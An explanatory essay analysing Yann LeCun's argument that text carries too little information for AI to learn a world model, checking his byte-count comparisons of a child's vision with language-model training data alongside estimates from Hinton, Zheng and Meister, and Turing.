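# Arguments that text carries too little information to build a world model

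## What the argument claims

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge from written text. Some AI researchers argue that text carries too little information for any system, however large, to work out how the physical world behaves. They think that to match people, a machine will have to learn mainly from something richer, such as video. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is the most prominent of these critics. "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text," he said in a spring 2026 interview with Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*.

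LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often described as computing's Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In the late 1980s he built the convolutional neural network, a design that phone cameras and driver-assistance systems still use. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, a report on a talk he gave in Paris in July 2026, he then spent twelve years as chief AI scientist at Meta before leaving over the company's turn towards language models. He is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, a company that has raised about a billion dollars to build an alternative. Fortune (2025) described its aim as AI that understands physics, keeps a lasting memory and plans complex actions. The customers LeCun has in mind run factories, engines, robots and hospitals. (Gamble's own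 firm is an investor in AMI Labs.)

### Units and machines

Part of the argument is about quantities. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, such as whether a coin came up heads. A byte is eight bits, enough to distinguish 256 possibilities, so a computer storing plain English uses one byte for each letter and five for "table". Language models process text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. A model might take "table" as one token and split "tablecloths" into "table", "cloth" and "s".

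A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that learns mainly by predicting the next token of text. After "the cup rolled off the", a good model gives "table" a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, LeCun explains that such a model generates text by computing a probability for every token in its vocabulary, drawing one, adding it to the text and starting again with the longer text. Engineers call this autoregressive prediction.

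In self-supervised learning, the learner predicts hidden or future parts of the data from the rest. Nobody has to label the training text, because it already contains the right answers. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) illustrated this with a sentence with missing words ("This is a [...] of text extracted [...] a large set of [...] articles"), which the network has to fill in with "piece", "from" and "news". Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, on a large amount of general data. A model pretrained on much of the web, for instance, needs only a comparatively small set of sample conversations to become a usable assistant.

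### Two senses of "world model"

Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of "world model", a term researchers use in both a broad and a narrow sense. In the broad sense, a world model is an internal representation from which a system can work out the state of its surroundings and what would follow from events or actions, regardless of where the system got its information or whether it ever acts. In the narrow sense, the model must also work from sensory input and support planning.

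LeCun generally has the narrow sense in mind. In the lecture that Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports, he defined a world model as a system that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would result. In symbols:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the system's estimate of the state of the world at time $t$, $a_t$ is an action it is considering, and $f$ is the world model. To plan, the system runs $f$ forward on several imagined sequences of actions, scores each predicted end state by its distance from the goal, and carries out the best-scoring sequence. LeCun told Fridman that $s_t$ needs to include only what is relevant to the plan, so it can leave out most of the world.

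A world model can also work without taking an action as input. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation with the Google executive James Manyika, LeCun separates "conditional" models, which take an action as input, from "unconditional" ones, which predict only how things will unfold by themselves. He gives the example of astronomers, who can predict where Mars will be next year but cannot move it. An unconditional model meets the broad definition, but a system cannot use it to compare one action with another.

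A cup near the edge of a table shows how far apart the two senses can lie. Suppose someone types that a full cup stands with a third of its base over the edge, and that a cat is walking towards it. A system with a world model in the broad sense holds something inside it that stands for the cup's position and the cat's path. From this it can work out that a nudge outwards will tip the cup, that the coffee will end up on the floor, and that moving the cup inwards removes the danger. If the story changes so that someone has glued the cup down, the predictions change too. (A system that had merely memorised "cups fall off tables" would miss the glue, and would have no world model in either sense.)

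If the same system had a camera, an arm and a real cup, it would have to find the cup in a grid of pixels, judge how full it is, predict how far a push of a given strength would slide it, and compare several pushes before making one. Its skill with the story doesn't guarantee that it can do any of this.

A text-only model has no sensory input, so it lacks a world model in the narrow sense no matter what it has learned or how much information text carries. The claim worth testing is that text carries too little information for a system to learn what cups do, even well enough to follow the story. LeCun appears to mean something this strong. He told Gamble that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions, and he made no exception for actions described in words.

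### The four premises

LeCun has made his case mostly in talks, posts and interviews, and he stresses different parts at different times. His argument, put in order, is as follows.

1. A child's senses deliver as much data as all public text, or far more.
2. The amount of data limits how much of the world a system can learn.
3. Language records only a small part of human knowledge.
4. A system can learn the missing part from video, by self-supervised prediction.

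Conclusion: text alone cannot yield a world model.

The "or" in premise 1 reflects a change in LeCun's figures. In 2024 he said a four-year-old had taken in fifty times as much data as an LLM, but by 2026 he was describing the two amounts as roughly equal. The newer version is easier to defend but proves less, because if the child and the model receive the same amount of data, the amount can't explain the difference between them. The argument then has to depend on what the data contains.

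Premise 2 links the number of bytes to how much a system can learn, and LeCun rarely states it outright. He came closest with Fridman, when he asked whether a system could build a world model by predicting words and answered "Most probably no," because language has low bandwidth and "there's just not enough information there". Fridman had already objected that language is highly compressed, so a byte of it may hold far more information than a byte of video. LeCun did not dispute this, but replied that the environment is much richer than anything people can express in language. That may well be true, but it is premise 3 and does not defend premise 2.

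LeCun had earlier suggested the opposite. In a 2023 post that Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* reproduces, he complained that LLMs train on text that would take a person 20,000 years to read and still fail at elementary logic, while crows, parrots and octopuses become clever on far less training data. Later in the post, he calculated that a two-year-old has seen about thirty times more data than an LLM. The two remarks are consistent only if "less data" means fewer words and "more data" means more bytes of visual input. Even then, the first remark is a complaint about how efficiently LLMs learn, and answering it would take a better learner rather than more data.

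LeCun supports premise 3 with examples of everyday skills. The Next Web (2024) quoted him as saying, "Most of human knowledge is actually not language." He asked Fridman to picture a water bottle rotated ninety degrees, and pointed out that this takes no words. A ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go and a seventeen-year-old can learn to drive in about twenty hours, and LeCun argues that no machine matches either. He connects these cases with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that much of what is hard for people, such as chess, is easy for computers, and vice versa.

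On a weaker reading of this premise, people have not written down most of their practical knowledge, and a text-only model could learn it if they did, or if the model could infer it from what they have written. On a stronger reading, words cannot convey this knowledge at all. LeCun's examples mostly support the weaker reading. People can rotate a bottle in their minds without words, but this does not show that a system could not work out the result from a description of bottles. His reply to Fridman about the richness of the environment depends on the stronger reading.

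Premise 4 is the proposed remedy. Speaking in Paris in February 2025, LeCun called for systems that learn world models from sensory input and pick up "intuitive physics" from video (the passage is transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*). By intuitive physics he means what infants learn without lessons, such as that unsupported objects fall and solid ones do not pass through each other. He thinks systems can learn this well from video because video is redundant. Each frame largely repeats the one before, and the pattern of repetition shows how objects hold together and move.

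He attaches a condition that comes from his own failures. For about ten years, he and his colleagues trained networks to predict the coming frames of a video pixel by pixel, which he says did not work. A pen balanced upright on someone's palm will certainly fall when they let go, but nobody can predict in which direction, and a network that has to predict every pixel uses its capacity on such unpredictable details. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network turns the complete clip into an abstract summary, a second (often identical) network does the same for a damaged or partial version, and a predictor learns to get from the partial summary to the complete one. The summaries can leave out details that are impossible to predict. Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), which reposts the company's description of itself, describes the same plan for sensor data in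 general.

LeCun's favourite evidence from child development supports premise 4 less well than he suggests. He told Manyika that babies work out gravity at around eight months, and that at that age they systematically throw toys from their high chairs and watch them drop. But these babies are running experiments, which a network trained on recorded video can't do because it doesn't choose which objects to drop. The example therefore supports learning from the senses in general more than it supports learning from video.

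The conclusion also does not depend on every premise. Premises 1 and 2 form a complete argument from quantity, which fails if either is false. Premise 3, on its stronger reading, leads to the same conclusion without any byte counts. Premise 4 does not help show that text is insufficient, because text might teach enough about the physical world even if video teaches a great deal about it.

The argument that AI can't reach human-level intelligence without a world model assumes that such intelligence requires one. LeCun openly holds this view, but he also accepts that LLMs are strong in code, mathematics and law, where language supports the reasoning, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, which reports on a speech he gave in India in February 2026. Someone could therefore agree with him about world models and still expect text-trained systems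 to outdo people in all three fields.

### Arguments about meaning and about method

People often raise two other objections to language models alongside this one, partly because LeCun accepts all three and moves between them in a single talk.

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that words mean nothing to a system that cannot connect them with the things they stand for, a difficulty known as the symbol grounding problem. On this view, a model that has read every sentence ever written about lemons still means nothing by "sour". More text would not help, but a simple sensor that tied a few words to their objects might. Someone who objects only to the shortage of data should instead expect more informative text to help and a sensor that delivers few bytes to help little. LeCun told Fridman that he is "clearly in the camp" that thinks intelligence needs grounding in some reality,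 though he allowed that a simulated reality would be enough.

The objection about method is that next-token prediction is the wrong way to build an intelligent system, whatever it learns from. In the Harvard lecture LeCun gave this its own slides, well apart from the comparison with a child. If every token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

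$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has a one per cent chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37 per cent of the time, and one of 500 tokens less than one per cent of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model never recovers from one, so it does not apply to a system that notices and corrects its mistakes. LeCun also told Manyika that a pure LLM does not search through possible answers for the best one. He regards generating many answers and then rating them as a very primitive form of search. Neither objection depends on what the tokens represent.

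Two hypothetical systems show how the objection about quantity of data differs from the objection about method. A next-token predictor trained on tokens that encode a million hours of video has plenty of sensory data, so only the objection about method applies to it. A JEPA trained only on text uses the method LeCun recommends, but by his premises it would still know too little about the world. He was careful about this distinction with Fridman, saying that a system could "probably" build a world model by prediction and that the problem was predicting words. He was less careful in Paris in 2026, where, The Next Web reports, he faulted language models for knowing the world only through text "or through images turned into tokens and mixed with text". A model that takes in images does not, in principle, lack visual data, so his complaint about images concerns method.

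## Counting the bytes: a child's eyes and the world's text

LeCun supports the first premise, that a child's senses deliver at least as much data as all public text, with a short calculation. He has published two versions of it. Both consider a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours, and both count only the signals in the optic nerves, which connect the eyes to the brain and have about a million fibres each. The versions differ in their estimates of how much data a fibre carries and how much text a language model is trained on.

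### Early 2024: fifty to one

LeCun presented the first version in a lecture at the University of Washington in January 2024. He took a language model that had read $10^{13}$ (ten trillion) tokens and counted two bytes for each:

$$10^{13}\ \text{tokens}\times 2\ \text{bytes}=2\times10^{13}\ \text{bytes}$$

By his reckoning, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through that much text. For the child, he assumed that each fibre carries ten bytes a second:

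$$16{,}000\ \text{h}\times 3{,}600\ \text{s/h}\times 2{,}000{,}000\ \text{fibres}\times 10\ \text{bytes/s}\approx1.15\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

The child's total is 58 times the model's, and LeCun rounded this down to 50.

His figure for text was high for models of the time. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023), an earlier rough count, also used two bytes per token, enough to number every entry in a vocabulary of 65,536. Meta's Llama 65B was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or $2.8\times10^{12}$ bytes at that rate. Another slide in LeCun's lecture gives 1 to 2 trillion tokens as the usual amount of training data. With that figure, the child would have taken in roughly 300 to 600 times as many bytes as the model.

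LeCun made the same comparison in an online post, which Le (2025) reproduces in *Model Distillation*. In Le's copy, the text comes to $10^{13}$ bytes, half the figure on the slides, partly because the calculation wrongly includes a factor of 0.75 words per token. With that figure, the child would have taken in about 100 times as much data as the text contains, but the post still gives the ratio as 50. LeCun concludes that text is "too low bandwidth and too scarce a modality" for learning how the world works.

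At Harvard in March, LeCun added that the child takes in more data than the model within 300 hours. The arithmetic is right (the exact figure is 278), but the result is a problem for his argument. A newborn who is awake for eight hours a day would reach that point at five weeks, while still knowing almost no physics. By LeCun's own account, babies don't work out gravity until they are about eight months old. Some of the delay must come from brain growth, but that would mean the baby is not limited by the amount of data.

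On the Lex Fridman Podcast the same month, he went through the calculation and said it showed that people take in far more information through their senses than through language, and that most of their knowledge therefore comes from observing and interacting with the world. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. A person could receive most of their bytes through their eyes and still learn most of what they know about medicine, for example, from reading.

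### From 2025: one to one

LeCun has since revised both sides. He now puts the text at 20 to 30 trillion tokens of three bytes each, which at the upper end is just under $10^{14}$ bytes. He told Gamble that each nerve fibre carries about one byte a second, a tenth of his earlier figure, so the two eyes together deliver 2 megabytes a second:

$$57{,}600{,}000\ \text{s}\times 2{,}000{,}000\ \text{bytes/s}\approx1.15\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

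The reading time has gone up to 400,000 years. At the reading speed he assumed in 2024, that is about 23 trillion tokens, so the newer figures are consistent with one another.

With 30 trillion tokens, the child's total is now 1.3 times the model's, a ratio smaller by a factor of 45. The slower fibres account for a factor of 10, the extra tokens for a factor of 3, and the larger tokens for a factor of 1.5. The token count tripled even though LeCun's post had described 10 trillion tokens as pretty much all the good text publicly available on the internet.

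His conclusion stayed the same when the numbers changed, so the fiftyfold gap was probably never the main basis for it. Anyone who was persuaded by that gap has reason to reconsider.

Over four years, a megabyte a second in each optic nerve gives the total above, which is about the same as the text. The way the comparison is described can still make it sound like a large advantage for the child. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* introduces it by saying that people take in "vastly larger amounts of visual data", which isn't true over four years, and reports the text as $10^{14}$ bytes and the optic nerve as carrying about a megabyte.

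The striking gap between the child's four years and a reader's 400,000 comes from comparing a person's eyes with the same person's reading speed. Someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 17 bytes a second (at three bytes a token), against 2 million through the optic nerves. A language model is not limited to that speed and processes the whole corpus in one training run. The gap is a good reason for a child not to learn physics from books alone, but it is little evidence about what a machine can learn from text.

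Machines also have plenty of video. LeCun points out that people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube about every 30 minutes. V-JEPA 2, a video model built on his preferred design, trained on more than a million hours, according to the abstract quoted on Language Log. That is over sixty times what a four-year-old has seen. If the amount of visual data were decisive, the model should understand the physical world much better than any child does.

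### What an optic nerve carries

The newer fibre rate is the better one. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), Koch, McLean and colleagues measured how much information the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, sends to the brain. They recorded the activity of guinea pig ganglion cells, which send brief electrical pulses, or spikes, along the long fibres that make up the optic nerve.

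The researchers showed each retina short films that imitated natural motion, including the jumps an eye makes as it moves from one object to another, and repeated each film 60 to 100 times. Any variation in a cell's response between showings of the same moment had to be noise, because the film had not changed. They could then calculate the information rate as

$$I = H_{\text{total}} - H_{\text{noise}}$$

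where $H_{\text{total}}$ is the variability of the cell's spike patterns over the whole film and $H_{\text{noise}}$ is the part that differs between repeats, both in bits per second.

Average rates ran from 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. The team multiplied each type's rate by its estimated numbers and arrived at about 875,000 bits a second for the guinea pig's 100,000 fibres. That is 8.75 bits per fibre, slightly more than one byte. A human retina has about a million ganglion cells, so at the same rate it would send nearly $10^7$ bits a second. Over 16,000 hours, two eyes would deliver

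$$2\times\frac{8.75\times10^{6}\ \text{bits/s}}{8\ \text{bits/byte}}\times 5.76\times10^{7}\ \text{s}\approx1.26\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

This is within ten per cent of LeCun's later total and about a ninth of his earlier one. The human figure assumes that our cells behave like a guinea pig's and that each cell is an independent channel. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption isn't quite true. Cells with overlapping views of the scene partly repeat one another, so the real total is probably lower.

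Other experiments give different rates, but none close to ten bytes (80 bits) a second. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses*, a review, cites an earlier guinea-pig study that found averages of 21 bits a second in one group of cells and 13 in another. Rabbit cells responding to flashing spots carried only 2 to 3.

LeCun's slides give no source for the figure of ten bytes per second per fibre, but it is close to an estimate of the most the optic nerve could carry. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimate that very strong stimuli can drive a million fibres at an average of 50 spikes a second, with about two bits in each spike. That is a maximum of 100 million bits a second for one eye, or 12.5 bytes per second per fibre. In the guinea pigs watching natural scenes, the main cell types averaged between 3 and 8 spikes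 a second. LeCun's 2024 calculation in effect assumes that a child's eyes send data at close to the maximum rate for every waking minute.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister's best-known estimate, that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second, is far smaller. An advanced typist, for example, makes ten keystrokes a second, and each carries only about one bit of new information because English is so predictable. A Rubik's cube has about $2^{65}$ possible arrangements, and one record-holder studied it for 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, which works out at 12 bits a second.

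The figure of 10 bits a second is the rate at which a person settles the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the key is pressed does not. A toddler who watches a ball roll under the sofa and does nothing has produced no bits in this sense, but may well have learned something. It would therefore be a mistake to put this figure into LeCun's formula and shrink the child's four years to 72 megabytes, less than a millionth of the text.

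Zheng and Meister also argue that people learn at about 10 bits a second, so that even someone who never slept would acquire less than 4 gigabytes in a hundred years. To answer the objection that the brain may absorb far more without our noticing, they cite an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual wiring adapted to seeing lines within a 40-degree range instead of all 360 degrees, a change that takes only $\log_2(360/40)\approx3$ bits to learn.

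This answer covers only simple statistics, such as the angles of lines, so it is little help in estimating how much a child retains about faces, rooms or falling cups. The authors also concede that nobody can directly test whether a brain takes in information faster than its behaviour can reveal. Their figure is therefore weak evidence against LeCun's count.

The count depends heavily on where one measures. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the light-detecting cone cells in one eye at 1.6 billion bits a second. At the cones, a four-year-old's visual data comes to about $2.3\times10^{16}$ bytes. In the optic nerve it is about $10^{14}$ bytes, and in behaviour less than $10^8$. The nerve is a sensible place to count, since everything we see has to pass through it. But the retina has already compressed the signal at least tenfold by then, and the brain then discards most of what arrives.

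### How far the ratio moves

Modest changes to the calculation's inputs can reverse the result, even when visual data is always measured at the optic nerve. The table starts from LeCun's later version and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | New value | Child's bytes ÷ text's bytes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16,000 hours; 1 byte/s per fibre; 30 trillion tokens of 3 bytes | 1.3 |
| Fibre rate | 0.23 bytes/s (rabbit cells, flashing spots) | 0.3 |
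| Fibre rate | 2.6 bytes/s (fastest guinea-pig group) | 3.4 |
| Fibre rate | 10 bytes/s (LeCun in 2024) | 13 |
| Waking hours | 8,000 (half as many) | 0.6 |
| Waking hours | 90,000 (a 17-year-old) | 7.2 |
| Bytes per token | 2 (LeCun in 2024) | 1.9 |
| Bytes per token | 0.5 (one bit per letter) | 7.7 |
| Size of corpus | 10 trillion tokens (LeCun in 2024) | 3.8 |
| Size of corpus | 1.4 trillion tokens (Llama 65B) | 27 |
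| All 2024 values together | 10 bytes/s; 10 trillion tokens of 2 bytes | 58 |

The row for half a byte per token deals with a mismatch of units. Koch and colleagues measured information after removing the noise, whereas LeCun counted the storage space that text takes up. Storing a letter takes eight bits, but Zheng and Meister estimate that only about one of those bits is new information. Counting only the new information in text makes the child's visual data nearly eight times as large as the text. A fair comparison would also have to remove the predictable part of the child's visual data, which would lower the ratio by an unknown amount.

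The row for the 17-year-old is relevant to LeCun's example of the teenager who learns to drive with twenty hours of practice. The teenager has already spent about 90,000 hours looking at the world, and seems a slower learner if those hours are counted.

### What the count leaves out

Hearing, touch and the signals the child gets from moving its own body would all add to its total. Movement probably matters less for the bytes it adds than for letting the child run experiments, such as dropping a toy from a high chair. A few bytes from a well-chosen experiment can settle a question that hours of watching would leave open.

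The count also treats the child's brain as blank at birth. Zheng and Meister put an upper limit of roughly 0.8 gigabytes on what genes could contribute, by assuming that all of the human genome's 3 billion or so bases (the chemical letters of DNA) shape the brain and that each carries two bits. That is negligible beside $10^{14}$ bytes of vision. But evolution may have used it to give infants a head start with objects and other people, and a small amount of the right structure could save a learner an enormous amount of data. The size of a source is therefore a poor measure of how much it contributes to a child's knowledge.

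The calculation counts only text for the machine. That made sense for the language models LeCun had in mind in 2024, but frontier models now also train on images and video. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that a comparison between these models and sighted people must include the models' visual data, and that it should also include blind and deafblind people. Counting the visual data would shrink the child's lead or reverse it. Including blind and deafblind people would test whether people who receive far fewer bytes understand the world far less well.

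### Counting words instead

A child receives far fewer words than a language model. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words, and as few as 6 million in homes with little talk. A 20-year-old who reads a lot might reach 400 million. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was trained on 500 billion tokens. Frank estimates that models receive a thousand to a hundred thousand times as much language as people do.

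The gap has widened since. Thirty trillion tokens are about 22 trillion words, roughly 375,000 times what a five-year-old in a talkative home has heard. *AI Learning Efficiency* uses deliberately high assumptions for the child, 100 words a minute for twelve hours a day over four years, and still gets only 105 million words.

People usually draw the opposite lesson from this comparison, that language models learn inefficiently. Frank offers three explanations for the gap, which may all be partly true. Children may be born with some knowledge or with brains that quickly develop it. They may use their other senses to work out what words refer to. And much of the language they hear comes from adults who simplify it and respond to what the child says or does. He adds that some of the gap may come from the tests, since psychologists give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while language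 models are often tested on complex reasoning problems.

LeCun's argument relies on the second explanation, which may well be the main one. If it is, children manage with so few words because they see so much. But this would show only that vision can make up for a shortage of language. A language model has no vision and several hundred thousand times as many words as a child, and neither count measures whether the extra words make up for what it cannot see.

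## How many bits a learner needs

The claim that text carries too little information depends on how much is enough. Comparing a language model with a child doesn't establish that amount, because a child may take in far more than it needs. A few people have tried to estimate it more directly, but their answers differ widely. Geoffrey Hinton's reasoning leads to about $10^{14}$ bits over a lifetime. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine would come up with Einstein's theory of gravity after three frames of video.

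### One bit per connection

In 1996 Hinton, who later shared the Turing Award with LeCun, was discussing how people learn to see. *Unsupervised Learning*, a set of lecture slides from New York University, quotes his argument. Nobody gives us the right answers while we are learning to see, he pointed out. A mother occasionally says "that's a dog", but this is worth a few bits at most. He then compared the number of connections in the brain's visual system with the number of seconds in a life (his round figure comes to 32 years):

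$$\frac{10^{14}\ \text{connections}}{10^{9}\ \text{seconds}}=10^{5}\ \text{connections per second}$$

Learning one bit a second would therefore be no use. A person needs something like $10^5$ bits a second, and Hinton thought that many could come only from "the input itself".

In *A Path to AI*, a talk from around the end of 2016, LeCun quotes a version of the argument that Hinton posted on Reddit in 2014. Hinton now gave $10^{14}$ as the number of connections in the whole brain, and he wrote of "dimensions of constraint" where he had earlier written of bits. LeCun adds that Hinton had been making the point since the late 1970s.

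Hinton's argument against learning from labels supports learning by predicting the input, which for a language model is text. It would be an objection to learning from text only if text could not provide bits fast enough.

For a human reader, it can't. If each token carries about four bits of new information (one per letter, as Zheng and Meister estimate), someone reading 250 words a minute takes in about 22 bits a second, which is 4,500 times too slow. But Hinton's rate depends on the length of a human life, and a machine can process many passages at once. Suppose a training run gets through thirty trillion tokens in a hundred days:

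$$\frac{3\times10^{13}\ \text{tokens}\times 4\ \text{bits}}{8.64\times10^{6}\ \text{s}}\approx1.4\times10^{7}\ \text{bits/s}$$

This is 140 times the rate Hinton said was needed, and close to the 16 million bits a second that LeCun now estimates for a child's two optic nerves. Public text totals $1.2\times10^{14}$ bits, or roughly one for every connection in Hinton's calculation.

Hinton's division also assumes that each connection needs about one bit from experience, and there are good reasons to doubt this. A convolutional network, for example, uses the same small set of numbers at every position in an image, so learning a few hundred numbers can set the strengths of millions of connections. The brain doesn't copy its connections in this way, but genes may provide rules for wiring whole groups of them.

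The lecture slides that quote Hinton also reproduce a page from the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the network that persuaded many researchers to use deep learning for images. The page provides a useful test. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that serve as its connections. Each training picture had one of 1,000 labels, so each label carried $\log_2 1000\approx10$ bits. The labels for all 1.2 million or so pictures came to about 12 million bits, or a fifth of a bit per parameter. AlexNet's designers found that this was too little to prevent considerable overfitting, in which a network learns the peculiarities of its training pictures and then does badly on new ones.

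So far this supports Hinton, but the designers managed without collecting five times as many labels. One of their main remedies was to crop each picture in many slightly different positions and add mirror images, which made the training set 2,048 times larger. The copies reused the original labels, but they added something the designers already knew, that an object stays the same when it moves or faces the other way. One bit per connection may be a fair rule of thumb for a learner that starts with no assumptions, but a learner with good assumptions can manage with less.

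### LeCun's cake

LeCun used similar reasoning in a famous slide at the 2016 NIPS machine-learning conference. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), he said that if intelligence is a cake, "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry on top. He measured each part by how much information the machine has to predict.

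In reinforcement learning, a system tries something and occasionally receives a score, such as a point in a video game. LeCun estimated that this provides a few bits for some samples. In supervised learning, the system predicts an answer that a person has supplied, which he estimated provides 10 to 10,000 bits per sample. An AlexNet label is at the bottom of that range. His example of unsupervised learning was predicting the next frames of a video, which he estimated provides millions of bits per sample. One colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels, stored at 24 bits a pixel, is 7.4 million bits, so his estimate for video is about right if a sample is a frame or two.

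He concluded from these figures that the more information a machine has to predict, the larger it can be and the fewer samples it needs for its size.

In *A Path to AI*, the slide just before the cake lists the same three kinds of learning with the same counts. Under the millions of bits for video, LeCun added a warning: "But these are unreliable bits!" The warning matters a great deal, because many of those bits record unpredictable details, like the direction in which LeCun's balanced pen will fall. How many of the millions are worth learning is therefore unknown, and the cake slide itself did not mention the problem. (The difference between raw bits and learnable ones needs a fuller treatment of its own.)

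In February 2019 LeCun changed the label on the largest part of the cake from "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" learning. He showed the cake again that October in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (LeCun, 2019), with the same counts but without the warning about unreliable bits. The earlier slide now described the three kinds of feedback as "weak", "medium" and "a lot".

In the same talk, LeCun wrote that self-supervised learning "works great" for language and "so-so" for recognising images. This gap grew much wider over the next few years. Self-supervised pretraining became the bulk of the work in building the leading AI systems, as LeCun had predicted with his cake analogy, but the material was mostly text. "I did not expect that its success would be primarily in NLP," LeCun told Manyika in a 2026 conversation, referring to natural language processing, the branch of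 AI that deals with text. He also said that he had been surprised at how well a simple form of prediction works for text, and that learning from video has turned out to be much harder.

Text should have been a poor choice of training data by LeCun's measure, the number of bits per sample. A passage of 2,000 tokens supplies about 8,000 bits of new information, which is within the range he gave for supervised learning, the "icing" in his cake analogy. Yet researchers had trouble with video, which supplies about a thousand times more bits per sample.

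LeCun's explanation is that the number of possible words is finite, so a model can give each one a probability, whereas nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible frame of video. He rightly treats this as a reason to look for a better way of learning from video. It also means that the number of bits available was a bad guide to how much a system would learn.

### What a reward is worth

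Long before LeCun, Alan Turing argued in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that if a teacher can communicate with a pupil only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments given. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and who would be hit many times before learning it because every wrong guess earns a blow. Turing concluded that a machine would need other channels too, such as a language in which the teacher could give it orders.

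Reinforcement learning researchers disliked having their field compared to the cherry on a cake. A group at the AI company DeepMind replied with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, to argue that many small rewards can add up. Pieter Abbeel of the University of California, Berkeley, showed this picture at the same conference in 2017, along with a method called Hindsight Experience Replay. According to Synced, the method treats whatever happened as if it had been the goal. If a robot tries to push a puck to one spot and it slides to another, the system records a successful push to the second spot. The robot can then learn from the failed attempt, but the extra information comes from watching where the puck went, so this is learning from the input, as Hinton recommended.

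LeCun's main complaint about reinforcement learning was that it takes too many attempts. His 2019 slides mention one system that needed 83 hours of play to do as well on Atari games as people do after 15 minutes, and another that needed 10,000 years of simulated practice to handle a Rubik's cube with one robot hand. Simulated attempts are cheap, however, and a system can make as many as its owners will pay for.

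Since OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1, in 2024, AI companies have put a growing share of their computing power into reinforcement learning on language models. In the simplest version, which LeCun and Manyika discuss, the model writes many answers to a question and people rate them. If the answers are programs or mathematical proofs, a computer can check them instead.

One complete attempt at a task is called an episode. If the only feedback is a mark of right or wrong, and the model succeeds with probability $p$, the average information in the mark is

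$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail mark provides at most one bit on average, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds one time in a hundred, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because it nearly always fails and the mark rarely adds new information. The one-bit limit applies even to very long episodes. A proof of 10,000 tokens provides at most one bit, whereas predicting 10,000 tokens of ordinary text provides about 40,000.

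A hundred million episodes with one mark each would provide at most $10^8$ bits, less than a millionth of what thirty trillion tokens of text provide. Reinforcement learning, the cherry in LeCun's cake analogy, uses a considerably larger share of computing than it once did, but it still provides very few bits, which is how LeCun measured it.

An episode can provide more information if a checker marks each step of a proof separately, or if a system that runs its own programs can read the error messages, which give it a second channel of the kind Turing wanted. But reinforcement learning can also do a lot with very few bits. A pretrained model can already write both good and bad proofs, so it only has to learn from the marks which kind to prefer. A hundred million marks would be of little use to a model that had never seen a proof. The value of a bit depends heavily on what the learner already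 knows, and adding up bits from different stages of training hides this.

### The size of the store

Another way to set a target is to estimate how much information a finished mind contains. Turing did this for his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage capacity at the time ranged from $10^{10}$ to $10^{15}$ bits. Turing favoured the lower estimates and thought that most of this capacity held visual impressions, with only a small fraction used for higher kinds of thinking. He wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than $10^9$ bits to play the game well, "at any rate against a blind man". He apparently meant that a blind opponent would have no visual memories, so the machine wouldn't need them either.

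For comparison, he gave the size of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* as $2\times10^9$ bits. He calculated that sixty programmers writing a thousand digits a day could produce the whole program in fifty years if none of their work was discarded. He wanted a faster method, so he proposed building a machine with the mind of a child and teaching it. He was not worried that such a machine might lack eyes. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, had shown that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

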